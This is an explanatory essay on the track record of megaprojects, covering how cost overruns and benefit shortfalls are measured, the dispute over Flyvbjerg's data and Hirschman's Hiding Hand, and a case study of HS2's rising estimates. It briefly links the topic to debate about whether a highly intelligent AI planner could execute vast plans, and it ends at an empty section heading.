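# The track record of megaprojects and large planned undertakings

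## What a large project's plan promises and how the result is measured

A megaproject is a large, complex project that usually costs a billion dollars or more, takes years to plan and build, and involves many public and private parties. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, airports, national health-record systems, fighter aircraft and space programmes. Much of the evidence on megaprojects comes from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg adds that megaprojects are meant to change the society around them, whereas ordinary projects fit into what is already there. He notes that the Merriam-Webster dictionary dates the word to 1976. By then, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had each cost billions of dollars.

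The billion-dollar threshold for megaprojects is a rule of thumb. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) classes anything above about 20 million euros as large-scale for the Netherlands. Much of the statistical evidence on "large" projects therefore comes from roads, bridges and tunnels that cost well under a billion dollars, and it may not apply to the largest projects.

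The record of these undertakings bears on a disagreement about artificial intelligence. Some people think a planner much more intelligent than any human could carry out vast plans that human organisations cannot. Others think large plans fail for reasons that intelligence does not remove. Past projects cannot settle this because people ran all of them, but they show what the obstacles have been.

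### From idea to operation

A public megaproject usually starts as an idea from a ministry, a city or a company. The promoters then write a business case. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026), which binds officials of the UK and Welsh governments, defines this as the document that gives a decision maker the information, evidence and comparison of options needed to judge a spending proposal. Its five parts cover why the project is needed, which option gives the best value, how the government will buy it, whether the government can afford it, and who will manage the work. Officials write it in successive versions. In the first, according to the Scottish Government's *The 3 phases of a business case*, they set out the problem and cut a long list of options to a short one. By the last, the full business case, they are comparing offers from suppliers.

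Next, a parliament, a public authority or a company board makes the decision to build. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) equates this decision with the final business case or the final investment decision. The owner then signs contracts, builders do the work, and operation begins, which is when the benefit can first be observed.

Real projects are less orderly. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) covers 25 road schemes that took 8.9 years on average, with generally more than half of that time passing before construction began. In the Netherlands, 24 of the 78 projects that Cantarelli and her co-authors studied started construction in the same year as the formal decision to build, or before it. The explanation they consider most likely is that the authorities had already decided and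 the formal vote only confirmed it.

### Three promises

At the decision to build, a plan makes three promises: what the project will cost, when it will open, and what good it will do. To check any of them an analyst needs a baseline, meaning the estimate of cost, date or benefit, fixed at a stated moment, against which to measure the outcome. The three deviations are then simple fractions:

- Cost overrun = (actual cost − baseline cost) / baseline cost, with both costs in constant prices
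- Schedule overrun = (actual duration − planned duration) / planned duration
- Benefit shortfall = (forecast benefit − actual benefit) / forecast benefit

Each fraction depends on choices that are seldom reported in headlines. The cost figure normally covers construction but not interest on loans. For the Channel Tunnel between England and France, construction cost 80 per cent more than planned and financing 140 per cent more. The schedule figure depends on when the clock starts. A two-year delay is 40 per cent of a five-year construction period but 20 per cent of a ten-year wait from the decision to the opening.

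The usual mistake in reading errors in benefit forecasts is to overlook whether the percentage is based on the forecast or the actual figure. *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reports that the forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain, an elevated urban railway, was 2.5 times actual traffic. The company was left with platforms too long for its trains and a garage full of idle carriages. The forecast was 150 per cent above actual traffic, which is the same as saying that traffic was 60 per cent below forecast. The same conversion reconciles two published averages for rail, an overestimate of 106 per cent in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) and a shortfall of 51.4 per cent that Flyvbjerg gives elsewhere.

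Researchers usually count passengers or vehicles in the first year of operation, and promoters object to this. A manager at Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, wrote to Flyvbjerg in 1999 that start-up years are a misleading guide because travellers need time to discover a new route. Flyvbjerg concedes that the fifth year would be better in principle, but few projects have both a forecast and a count for that year. He also points to projects whose traffic stayed low. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its passenger trains carried 45 per cent of the number forecast for the opening year, and the Humber Bridge in England had about half its forecast traffic after 16 years. Denmark's New Little Belt Bridge took more than 20 years to reach its forecast. These cases show that traffic that is low in the first year often stays low for a decade, but first-year traffic is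 still not a good measure of whether a bridge that will stand for a century was worth building.

### One railway, six overruns

In a hypothetical example, a parliament approves a railway in 2015 on an estimate of 10 billion in 2015 prices. Builders work on it from 2021 to 2025 and receive a total of 18 billion in the prices of those years. The headline overrun is (18 − 10) / 10, or 80 per cent.

That figure compares amounts in different years' prices, and a billion in 2023 buys less than a billion in 2015. To correct for this, an analyst needs a price index and the spending in each year. Suppose construction prices rise by 3 per cent a year and spending follows the profile that Flyvbjerg and colleagues assumed for five-year road projects in Hong Kong where the payment records were missing: 6 per cent of the total in the first year, then 22, 43, 23 and 6. Spending in 2023, the middle year,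 is then 7.74 billion. Prices have risen since 2015 by a factor of 1.03⁸, about 1.27, so that sum is worth 6.1 billion in 2015 prices. Converting all five years in the same way gives a total of 14.2 billion and reduces the overrun to 42 per cent. The overrun also depends on the choice of index. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year instead of 3, the total would be 15.4 billion and the overrun 54 per cent.

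The size of the overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. By the time the ministry signs the main contracts in 2020, engineers have surveyed the ground, the route has gained two tunnels, and the estimate is 13 billion, still in 2015 prices. The overrun from that estimate is 9 per cent. If the government had promised the line to voters in 2012 on an estimate of 8 billion in the same prices, the overrun from that promise would be 78 per cent.

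| Baseline | Estimate, in billions at 2015 prices | Overrun in constant prices | Overrun with inflation left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise, 2012 | 8 | 78% | 125% |
| Decision to build, 2015 | 10 | 42% | 80% |
| Contract, 2020 | 13 | 9% | 38% |

A minister can quote 9 per cent and an opponent 125 per cent for the same railway, and both figures are arithmetically correct.

The size of an overrun also depends on how reserves are treated. If the 10 billion included a reserve of 1 billion for surprises, an analyst who leaves the reserve out will report an overrun of 58 per cent, while one who keeps it in will report 42 per cent. The Dutch estimates usually include such reserves and the Hong Kong ones exclude them, so the two averages are not comparable without adjustment.

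In actual projects, too, the measured overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Cantarelli and colleagues had figures at each stage for 37 Dutch projects. On average, the estimate rose by 63.4 per cent between the first figure and the formal decision to build, and by another 19.7 per cent before construction began. The final cost was then 4.5 per cent below the estimate at the start of construction. In Hong Kong, the government records an estimate when it broadly accepts a project, another when it earmarks resources, and a third when the legislature's finance committee grants the money. Measured from those three points, the average cost overrun was 11, 6 and −1 per cent, and the average schedule overrun was 58, 30 and 18 per cent. Inflation complicates comparisons at least as much. Cantarelli and her co-authors name the mixing of nominal and constant prices as the main reason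 why studies disagree about the average size of overruns.

Project managers and researchers have openly disputed which budget is the right baseline. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) report in *Megaprojects and Risk* that the management of the Great Belt link in Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden complained to them that cost overruns should be measured from a later budget. Politicians had changed the designs after the vote, partly to protect the environment, and the companies saw no reason to answer for those changes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the best-known study of underestimated costs. According to Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, one of their objections was that using the budget at the decision to build inflates the overrun, and that the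 contract budget would be fairer.

The right baseline for measuring a cost overrun seems to depend on the question. The contract price is the right one for judging contractors. But if the question is whether the people who approved a project knew what they were approving, the baseline should be the estimate they had at the time, since later figures cannot have informed their vote. An overrun measured from that estimate includes improvements that politicians added on purpose and may have been glad to pay for, so it is evidence of a badly informed decision but only sometimes of waste.

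Even the date of the decision is open to argument. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses the term "real decision to build" for the moment when the parties actually commit. This can come well before the formal decision, and estimates at that earlier point are usually lower. In two Dutch cases, the overrun was four to five times larger when measured from the real decision. But no vote or signature marks that moment, so researchers use the formal date for large samples.

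### Keeping to the plan and reaching the goal

Flyvbjerg defines success in managing a megaproject as delivering it on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. The Channel Tunnel failed by that standard. Its revenue was half the forecast, its investors lost heavily, and a 2006 evaluation he cites found that the British economy would have been better off without it. But the tunnel succeeded as engineering, and Flyvbjerg himself calls its service fast, convenient and competitive. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400 per cent over budget but became one of the most famous buildings in the world.

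A project can succeed by keeping to its plan, above all on cost and date, or by reaching its goal, which means that it works and does what its sponsors wanted. It can also keep to its plan but miss its goal, as when a hospital computer system arrives on time and on budget but the doctors refuse to use it. A shortfall in benefits can count as either kind of failure, depending on its size. A railway with a tenth fewer passengers than forecast has fallen short of its plan, but if it runs nearly empty, it has failed to serve its purpose.

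How much each sense matters depends on the alternatives. A city choosing between a metro line and a fleet of buses needs to know the true cost of both, because an underestimate can lead it to pick the worse one. A government at war that wants a weapon nobody has built before may care far more about whether it will work than about what it will cost.

### Foreseeable risk and unforeseeable uncertainty

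When Eurotunnel offered shares to the public, it told investors that 10 per cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances in construction. The overrun was 80 per cent. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, treats such overruns as largely foreseeable. Changes of route or technical standard, bad ground and shifting prices trouble most projects, so planners should estimate them in advance, and an overrun is a sign that they underestimated the risk.

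Planners can estimate the allowance a project needs for cost overruns in two ways. Officials in Hong Kong list the project's risks, put a price on each and add up the prices. The other method uses the record of finished projects of the same kind instead of a list of risks. Using data on Hong Kong roads, Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculated that adding 13 per cent to an early cost estimate would leave an even chance of an overrun, and adding 44 per cent would cut that chance to one in five.

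Unforeseeable uncertainty concerns problems that planners could not have listed in advance. The builders of the first machine of its kind, for example, may run into an effect that nobody has ever observed. Soft ground in a tunnel is foreseeable, because tunnellers know they may meet it and can set money aside even if they don't know where it lies. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart, and anyone who has overspent has a reason to call the cause unforeseeable. Flyvbjerg argues that if forecasts went wrong only because the future is hard to predict, they should be too high about as often as they are too low, but traffic forecasts err mostly in one direction. This test is weaker for costs, because surprises during construction add expense more often than they remove it. Planners who know this can still allow for surprises without knowing what they will be.

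The final costs of finished projects help planners set a reserve for unforeseen costs, since they include the surprises that nobody had listed. This works for a motorway, which has hundreds of predecessors, but the reserve for the first project of its kind is a guess because there are no finished projects to consult.

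## Results across thousands of projects, and the dispute over them

Before 2002, the largest comparison of planned and actual transport costs covered 66 projects, and researchers disagreed about whether decision makers could trust the estimates. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. It compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, in constant prices. Final costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads.

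Cost overruns varied widely between projects. For the 33 bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation was 62 percentage points, almost twice the average overrun, so the average is a poor predictor of the overrun on any single project. The whole sample cost about $90 billion, or roughly $350 million per project.

The same three researchers later compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* reports that rail traffic was on average 51.4 per cent below forecast, but this figure covers only 25 projects. It excludes two German lines that carried about twice the forecast number of passengers, which the researchers treated as statistical outliers. Including both lines reduces the average shortfall to 39.5 per cent. Road traffic was on average 9.5 per cent above forecast, but for half of the 183 road projects,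 actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent.

### Eight project types and the Olympic Games

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, extended the comparison to 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They kept the decision to build as the baseline and usually measured benefits by first-year use, such as passenger numbers. Cost figures exist for 1,603 of the projects, benefit figures for 786, and both for only 327. Two thirds of the benefit figures come from roads.

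*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) compared the sports-related costs of 19 Olympic Games since 1960 with the budgets in the host cities' bids. Cities usually draw up new, higher budgets after they win, so the Olympic figure is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Projects with benefit data | Average benefit shortfall |
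|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 19 | 156% | – | – |
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 84 | 11% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 74 | 34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 23 | 19% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 23 | 6% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 20 | 1% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 26 | 4% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 532 | 4% |
| All except Olympics | 1,603 | 39% | 786 | 6% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester give 85 per cent for dams in their text but 96 per cent in their table, and only the second figure is consistent with the overall average of 39 per cent.

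The order of the rows is uncertain. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found highly significant differences between rail, roads and fixed links. Flyvbjerg and Bester, using a different statistical model on the larger sample, found few significant differences between types, and those were small. The benefit results also changed as the sample grew. Average road traffic was 9.5 per cent above forecast in the earlier study but 4 per cent below forecast in the larger sample, and the rail shortfall fell to 34 per cent.

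An average also hides the extreme cases. The cost data have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a normal curve. One measure of this, kurtosis, rises when a few very large deviations account for much of the spread. It is 3 for a normal curve, 6.5 for the benefit data and 724 for the cost data. In the Olympic data, costs more than doubled at 47 per cent of the Games, and Montreal in 1976 overran by 720 per cent. Without Montreal, the average Olympic overrun would drop from 156 to about 125 per cent. Large computing projects have a similar tail. Flyvbjerg classes one in six of them as statistical outliers, and these overran by 200 per cent on average.

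### The database of 16,000 projects

Flyvbjerg sums up the record as the "iron law of megaprojects": over budget, over time, over and over again. In the 2014 article that states this law, he estimated that about one project in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together. He got this figure by assuming that one in ten meets each target and multiplying the three fractions, not by counting projects. Multiplying is correct only if meeting one target doesn't affect a project's chance of meeting the others. Good managers and honest estimates would probably help with all three, so the true share should be higher.

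*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives newer figures from a database that has grown to more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Of these projects, 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Nuclear power stations are among the worst performers. Wind and solar farms stay much closer to their budgets, in part because builders assemble them from many copies of a small unit.

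The 0.5 per cent figure is now the best-known statistic about large projects, but it warrants more caution than the averages above. A researcher needs data on a project's cost, schedule and benefits to tell whether it met all three targets. In the 2021 study, only about one project in six had data on both cost and benefits, and fewer may have had schedule data as well. The figure may therefore rest on a small share of the 16,000 projects. It also doesn't show how far projects missed their targets, so a railway that overruns by 2 per cent counts the same as one that overruns by 200 per cent.

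Outsiders cannot settle such points because the database is not freely accessible. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, nevertheless calls it the most extensive source on how individual major projects perform, and does not dispute its value for studying forecast errors.

### Baselines and samples

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that the decision to build is an unfair baseline. Whether they are right depends partly on why a project changed after that decision. In Los Angeles, the builders of the Blue Line light railway added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost. On one view, the finished line was a different and safer project, so it makes no sense to compare its cost with the first estimate.

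Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters routinely leave out such items at first because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval, then add safety and environmental measures back one at a time, a practice known as "salami tactics". If so, promoters should be judged against the early estimate. But finding out whether promoters concealed an item or residents asked for it later requires reading each project's documents, because statistics on total cost do not separate the two.

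Another problem is that the projects in the data are not a random selection, since Flyvbjerg and his co-authors include a project when they can find reliable figures for it. In the 2002 study, they concede that their sample is probably unrepresentative but argue that true overruns are larger, because well-run projects tend to keep better records and managers with embarrassing figures have a reason to withhold them. They checked this against Swedish road projects from the national auditor, where selective reporting did not seem to be an issue, and found higher overruns than for roads in the full sample. This supports their argument for roads in one country. Elsewhere the data could overstate overruns, since some of the figures come from auditors and earlier researchers, who may have picked projects because they were already notorious.

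Even a complete list of finished projects would leave out those that were never built, and Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that this can create an apparent bias. Suppose nine proposed roads would each cost 100 million, and honest engineers estimate them at 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if a ministry builds the three roads with the lowest estimates, all three will overrun, by an average of 18 per cent. The fact that nearly all projects overrun is therefore not enough to show that anyone was dishonest or even optimistic. The ministry needs a larger reserve whatever the cause.

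### The record of English roads

In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) tried to avoid the sampling problem by studying all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Chapman, who works at the Oxford business school where Flyvbjerg held his chair, complains that influential claims about project failure rest on data nobody else can test. His study uses public data and lists every scheme.

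The median overrun was 2.4 per cent, and 42 per cent of the schemes met their budget or came in below it, compared with only 14 per cent in the 2002 transport sample. Savings on some English schemes exceeded the overspending on others, so the programme cost less than its combined budgets. Results improved over time, and the typical scheme in the later half of the period finished 6 per cent under budget. For at least one agency, this contradicts Flyvbjerg and Bester's finding that estimates have not improved.

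Chapman also measures from the final decision to invest, so the early baseline does not explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because he uses the median, the middle value in a ranked list, while Flyvbjerg uses the mean. A few very expensive failures pull up the mean but hardly move the median. Chapman cites a study of 620 Norwegian road projects with a mean overrun of 7.88 per cent and a median of 1.96. The median is the better guide to typical performance, as he says, but a finance ministry needs the mean because it must also pay for the few projects that go badly wrong. England's roads still look good on that basis, because their total cost was within the total budget.

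Chapman credits better estimating, stricter appraisal and better programme management. Larger budgets may also have contributed, since a project with a bigger budget is less likely to exceed it. In 2004 Britain's transport department published guidance by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues on correcting estimates for optimism. An agency that budgets more can reduce its overruns without building more cheaply, though the people who approve its projects are still better informed.

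It is unclear how far the English result applies to other projects. Most of the schemes cost tens of millions of pounds, and one experienced agency ran them all under close outside scrutiny. Roads also have the lowest average overrun of any project type in Flyvbjerg and Bester's table. The English record is good evidence that overruns are not inevitable, but it is a limited guide to dams or high-speed railways.

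### From forecast errors to lost welfare

Flyvbjerg and Bester draw a further conclusion from their data. When costs come out higher and benefits lower than planned, the ratio of benefits to costs in the business case was too high. They put the exaggeration at roughly 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project, and argue that governments probably approve investments that leave society worse off. The arithmetic for rail is simple. Actual benefits were 0.66 of the forecast and actual costs 1.40 times the estimate, so the true ratio was 0.66 / 1.40, or 47 per cent of the promised one. The promise was therefore too high by a factor of about 2.1. The same calculation for roads, which make up more than half of the cost sample, gives an exaggeration of only about 29 per cent. (Dividing one average by another is an approximation, since the average of many ratios can differ.)

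Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank writing in a personal capacity, accepts the forecast errors but rejects the conclusions about welfare drawn from them. The database records how far costs and use differed from forecasts, but not what the use was worth. A project may return much less than its promoters promised and still be worth more than it cost.

Välilä ran simulations to test whether errors of the observed size must destroy value. Flyvbjerg and Bester publish two sets of overall averages, and he used the worse set, which gives each project type equal weight. In that set, costs are 43 per cent over estimate and benefits 17 per cent under. He assumed a working life of 25 years and a discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose value compared with present ones, of 4 or 10 per cent. The size of the benefits was unknown, so he tried first-year benefits worth between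 10 and 50 per cent of the expected construction cost.

Under these assumptions, a road forecast to cost 100 million and yield benefits of 20 million a year ends up costing 143 million and yielding 16.6 million a year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, 25 years of those benefits are worth about 259 million today, so society still gains 116 million. If the forecast benefits had been 10 million a year, the actual benefits would be worth about 130 million, and the same percentage errors would turn an expected gain of 56 million into a loss of 13 million.

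Välilä then drew 1,000 random combinations of benefit level and discount rate from these ranges. The average project lost value in 12.5 per cent of the draws. Bus rapid transit, which has the worst forecast record, lost value in 49 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the range of benefits he chose. At the top of that range, a project that met its forecasts would earn back its construction cost in two years, which few railways could do, and Välilä himself says that the benefits of major infrastructure may well fall below the bottom. The simulations also ignore running costs. So they cannot show that most projects are worthwhile, and he does not claim that they do. They show only that forecast errors alone do not prove that a project lost value.

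The simulations do not address Flyvbjerg's second argument, that an exaggerated case for one project can lead a government to reject a better one. If the government can fund only one of two projects that would both benefit society, the country loses the difference between them, even though the chosen project's benefits exceed its costs. Välilä's calculation compares each project only with building nothing. Measuring this loss would require realistic estimates for the rejected projects, but the database has no data on them.

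### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

Some people defend underestimates as useful. The economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known case for this in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a book based on 11 projects. He argued that planners underestimate the difficulties ahead and would often refuse to start if they knew them. Once work is under way, they are committed and have to find solutions. They also underestimate their own ingenuity, and this second mistake makes up for the first. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand, because the difficulties seem to be hidden to the planners' advantage.

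Hirschman described two habits that hide a project's difficulties. Planners present the project as a copy of something that worked elsewhere, although local conditions will demand a good deal of invention, or as a comprehensive programme for which the experts already have all the answers. He thought both habits were crutches for people who lacked confidence in solving problems, and that planners would need them less with experience.

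Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested a prediction of this account. If unexpected ingenuity usually rescues projects, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. This happened in 22 per cent of the 327 projects with data on both. In the other 78 per cent, costs averaged 53 per cent above the estimate and benefits 11 per cent below. They also did not find the learning that Hirschman expected. Cost overruns neither rose nor fell over the decades, and benefit shortfalls grew slightly.

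Some projects do fit Hirschman's account. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent above forecast. A few such successes could in principle pay for many failures, as they do for investors in new companies. Flyvbjerg and Bester tested this and found that the gains from the successful minority did not offset the losses from the unsuccessful majority.

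Three scholars responded in *World Development*, and Flyvbjerg (2018) replied to them in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*. According to his summary, Philipp Lepenies denied that Hirschman had offered a testable theory. Flyvbjerg points out that Hirschman wrote about what people "typically" do, which is a claim about frequency. Graham Room objected that a count of first-year users misses a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. An extra 20 per cent would raise average rail benefits from 66 to 79 per cent of the forecast, still far too little to offset a 40 per cent cost overrun.

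Lavagnon Ika offered rival evidence by asking World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory on a seven-point scale. He found the Hiding Hand four times as common as the combination of cost overrun and benefit shortfall, which appeared in only 3 per cent of the projects. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their own projects too kindly, and that Ika counted four of the seven points as success and three as failure. The uneven scale seems a minor problem, since random answers would still have marked 43 per cent of the projects as failures on any one question. The reliance on memory is more serious, because supervisors had a stake in the projects they rated, and records of cost and use are better evidence than their recollections.

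Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test also has a weakness, which follows from Välilä's point about missing values. It compares the percentage rise in costs with the percentage rise in benefits, but these are percentages of different sums. Suppose a railway is forecast to cost 100 million and bring benefits of 300 million. If costs rise by 20 per cent and benefits by 10, the test counts the railway against Hirschman, although the extra benefit is 30 million and the extra cost only 20 million. The true share of rescued projects may therefore be somewhat higher than 22 per cent. Correcting for this would not add any project whose benefits fell below forecast, however, and on average they did.

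The test also cannot measure how much ingenuity the builders used. A railway with two thirds of its expected passengers might have had far fewer without improvisation. But in the data, such efforts seldom make up for the original error, which is enough to reject the Hiding Hand as a reason for approving a project on a low estimate.

### What survives the dispute

Even allowing for all of these criticisms, large projects tend to cost more than estimated at the decision to build, at least for railways, dams and the Olympic Games. Measuring from a later baseline reduces the overrun by leaving out earlier increases, and the best results the critics report are for roads of modest size. The exact averages are less certain, because they depend on which projects left usable records and a few disasters can move them by tens of percentage points. The 8.5 and 0.5 per cent figures are even harder to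 rely on until other researchers can see which projects they are based on.

The evidence on benefits is narrower than the slogan "over and over again" implies. Rail forecasts have clearly tended to exaggerate use. For roads, bridges and buildings, average use was close to the forecast, although individual forecasts could be badly wrong. It remains unclear whether the typical large project leaves society better or worse off, because the published data cover forecast errors but not the value of what people got.

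Almost everything in these datasets is also a kind of structure that engineers had built many times before. The Hiding Hand's failure to hold for roads and railways is therefore weak evidence about a weapon or spacecraft with no predecessor, where most of the work is solving unforeseen problems.

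## High Speed 2 and why estimates start too low

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. Britain's Department for Transport oversees the project, and HS2 Ltd, a company funded entirely by public money, is building it. Statistics on past railways show that estimates tend to be too low, but explain little about why. The reasons are easier to examine for HS2, because several official inquiries have reconstructed how its estimates were made and what ministers knew when they approved construction.

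### Fourteen years of estimates

The government first planned a network from London to Birmingham and on to Leeds and Manchester. LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039* puts the initial estimate at £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, with the first trains due in 2026. In May 2026 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, announced that the line from London to Birmingham alone would cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. The first trains should now start running between 2036 and 2039. They will start from Old Oak Common in west London, because the last stretch to Euston in central London will not open until between 2040 and 2043.

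The two estimates differ in both scope and prices. The government cancelled the lines beyond Birmingham in 2023, so the higher estimate is for a much shorter railway. The new range also mixes prices from different years, although LBC gives it in 2025 prices. According to *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, spending up to September 2025 is counted at the prices HS2 Ltd paid at the time, and only the remaining work is in 2025 prices. The range leaves out future inflation, so the final bill in cash will probably be higher.

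Sir Stephen Lovegrove, a former national security adviser, examined the civil service's part in HS2. His *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026) converts the London to Birmingham cost estimates made since 2012 to 2019 prices. He uses the top of each range, including contingency and the full cost of Euston station. The lower ends in the table come from the National Audit Office and, for 2024, from Civil Service World's *HS2 reset*.

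| Date of estimate | Railway covered | Prices | Estimate, in £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | London to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester | 2011 | 32.7 |
| 2012 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | up to 20.5 |
| 2013 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | up to 26.8 |
| 2020 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | 35 to 45 |
| 2023 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | 45 to 54 |
| 2024 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | 54 to 66 |
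| 2026 | London to Birmingham | 2019 | 70.9 to 82.2 |
| 2026, same estimate | London to Birmingham | Mixed | 87.7 to 102.7 |

In constant prices, the upper cost estimate for London to Birmingham has quadrupled since 2012. The government gave HS2 Ltd formal notice to proceed in 2020, which Lovegrove treats as effectively the final investment decision. Since then, the lower estimate has doubled and the upper estimate has risen by more than 80 per cent. The railway is unfinished, so all of these figures are still forecasts.

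### Speed, unfinished design and missing work

HS2 Ltd has broken down the cost increase from the £44.6 billion that the government approved in 2020 to £93.2 billion, the company's target within the new range. It attributes 34 per cent of the increase to inflation, 32 per cent to underestimating the time and cost of building and testing the railway, 23 per cent to inefficient delivery, and 11 per cent to necessary work that the original plan had missed. Excluding inflation, about two thirds of the increase comes from faults in the estimate and one third from inefficient delivery.

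The National Audit Office did not audit these shares, and two of the categories are hard to tell apart. If crews move less earth in a day than the plan assumed, an analyst can attribute the shortfall to slow work or to an assumption that was too high.

Mark Wild, who became HS2 Ltd's chief executive in December 2024, gives a simpler explanation in evidence published as the Transport Committee's *HS2 Progress Update* (2026). He accepts that inflation, which caused a third of the cost increase, was hard to foresee, partly because the war in Ukraine cut off the project's steel supply from Mariupol. He attributes the other two thirds to starting construction before the design was mature. The contracts also left most of the risk with the government and HS2 Ltd.

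Starting construction before the design is finished raises costs because contractors cannot reliably price an unfinished design. As engineers fill in the missing details, the estimate rises while crews and machines are already on site. Since 2020, the expected cost of Curzon Street station in Birmingham has risen from £0.6 billion to £1.3 billion, and that of Old Oak Common station from £2.0 billion to £4.3 billion. The National Audit Office cites immature design as one cause, along with underestimated complexity, cramped sites and replanning.

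Lovegrove also lists "gold plating", the pursuit of the highest possible speed, among the project's original sins. The designers planned for trains running at up to 360 km/h, compared with a maximum of 200 km/h on Britain's conventional lines and 300 km/h on its existing high-speed line. Designing for this speed led to a bespoke, highly engineered railway. Britain has no track on which to test trains at 360 km/h, according to the government's announcement, *Transport Secretary ends 'era of neglect' on HS2 with thorough reset* (WiredGov, 2026).

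In May 2026 the department cut the top speed to 320 km/h and dropped a system for driving the trains automatically, which allows HS2 Ltd to use simpler signalling already proven on other railways. HS2 Ltd expects to save between £1 billion and £2.5 billion and at least a year of work. Slower journeys will reduce the long-term benefits by about £1.3 billion, which is more than the low estimate of the savings.

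These savings are a poor measure of what the original speed cost. The builders will still finish the tunnels, bridges and embankments to the 360 km/h specification, because that work is well under way. A lower speed chosen before construction could have saved more, but HS2 Ltd's breakdown doesn't isolate the cost of speed.

### Weak oversight and the decision of 2020

Britain set up HS2 Ltd as a separate company so that it could hire expensive specialists and make commercial decisions quickly. Lovegrove believes this gave its leaders a false sense of independence. No private shareholder had money at stake, and no official from the transport department or the Treasury was a director before the notice to proceed. His interviewees described a "fortress mentality" and said that the board and senior managers had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. One board member complained in 2019 that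 the bulky information packs obscured bad news.

Government oversight was also weak. The senior official responsible for HS2 had other major rail projects to run, and the department relied on consultants for much of its commercial expertise. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told the Transport Committee that when he first met that official and the most senior person at HS2 Ltd, each brought a sheet of paper and none of their numbers agreed.

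HS2 Ltd also controlled its spending poorly. By March 2025, it had yet to verify nearly £5 billion of contractors' costs, and the backlog averaged 21 months. When the company and its contractors reviewed these costs, they identified about £500 million that fell outside the contracts or lacked records. Wild says that HS2 Ltd also no longer knew how much of the railway it had built.

Ministers had a chance to stop and reconsider in early 2020. An outside review led by Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd, had recommended going ahead with the full route. Official advice relied heavily on that review and concentrated on whether to proceed, without setting out the option of delaying construction to work on the design or the contracts. Lovegrove found that officials felt pressure to keep the project moving. Rail Engineer's *HS2 reset* reports that a 2025 inquiry by James Stewart similarly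 found that the project had put its schedule ahead of its costs.

Lord Berkeley, the deputy chair of Oakervee's panel, published a dissenting report in January 2020 that questioned the costs, the schedule and HS2 Ltd's competence. His figures were much closer to today's estimate than those ministers relied on. According to Lovegrove, however, there were good reasons at the time to doubt Berkeley's method, and some later cost increases had causes he had not identified. The accuracy of his figures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that ministers ignored a reliable forecast.

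### Optimism, deception and selection

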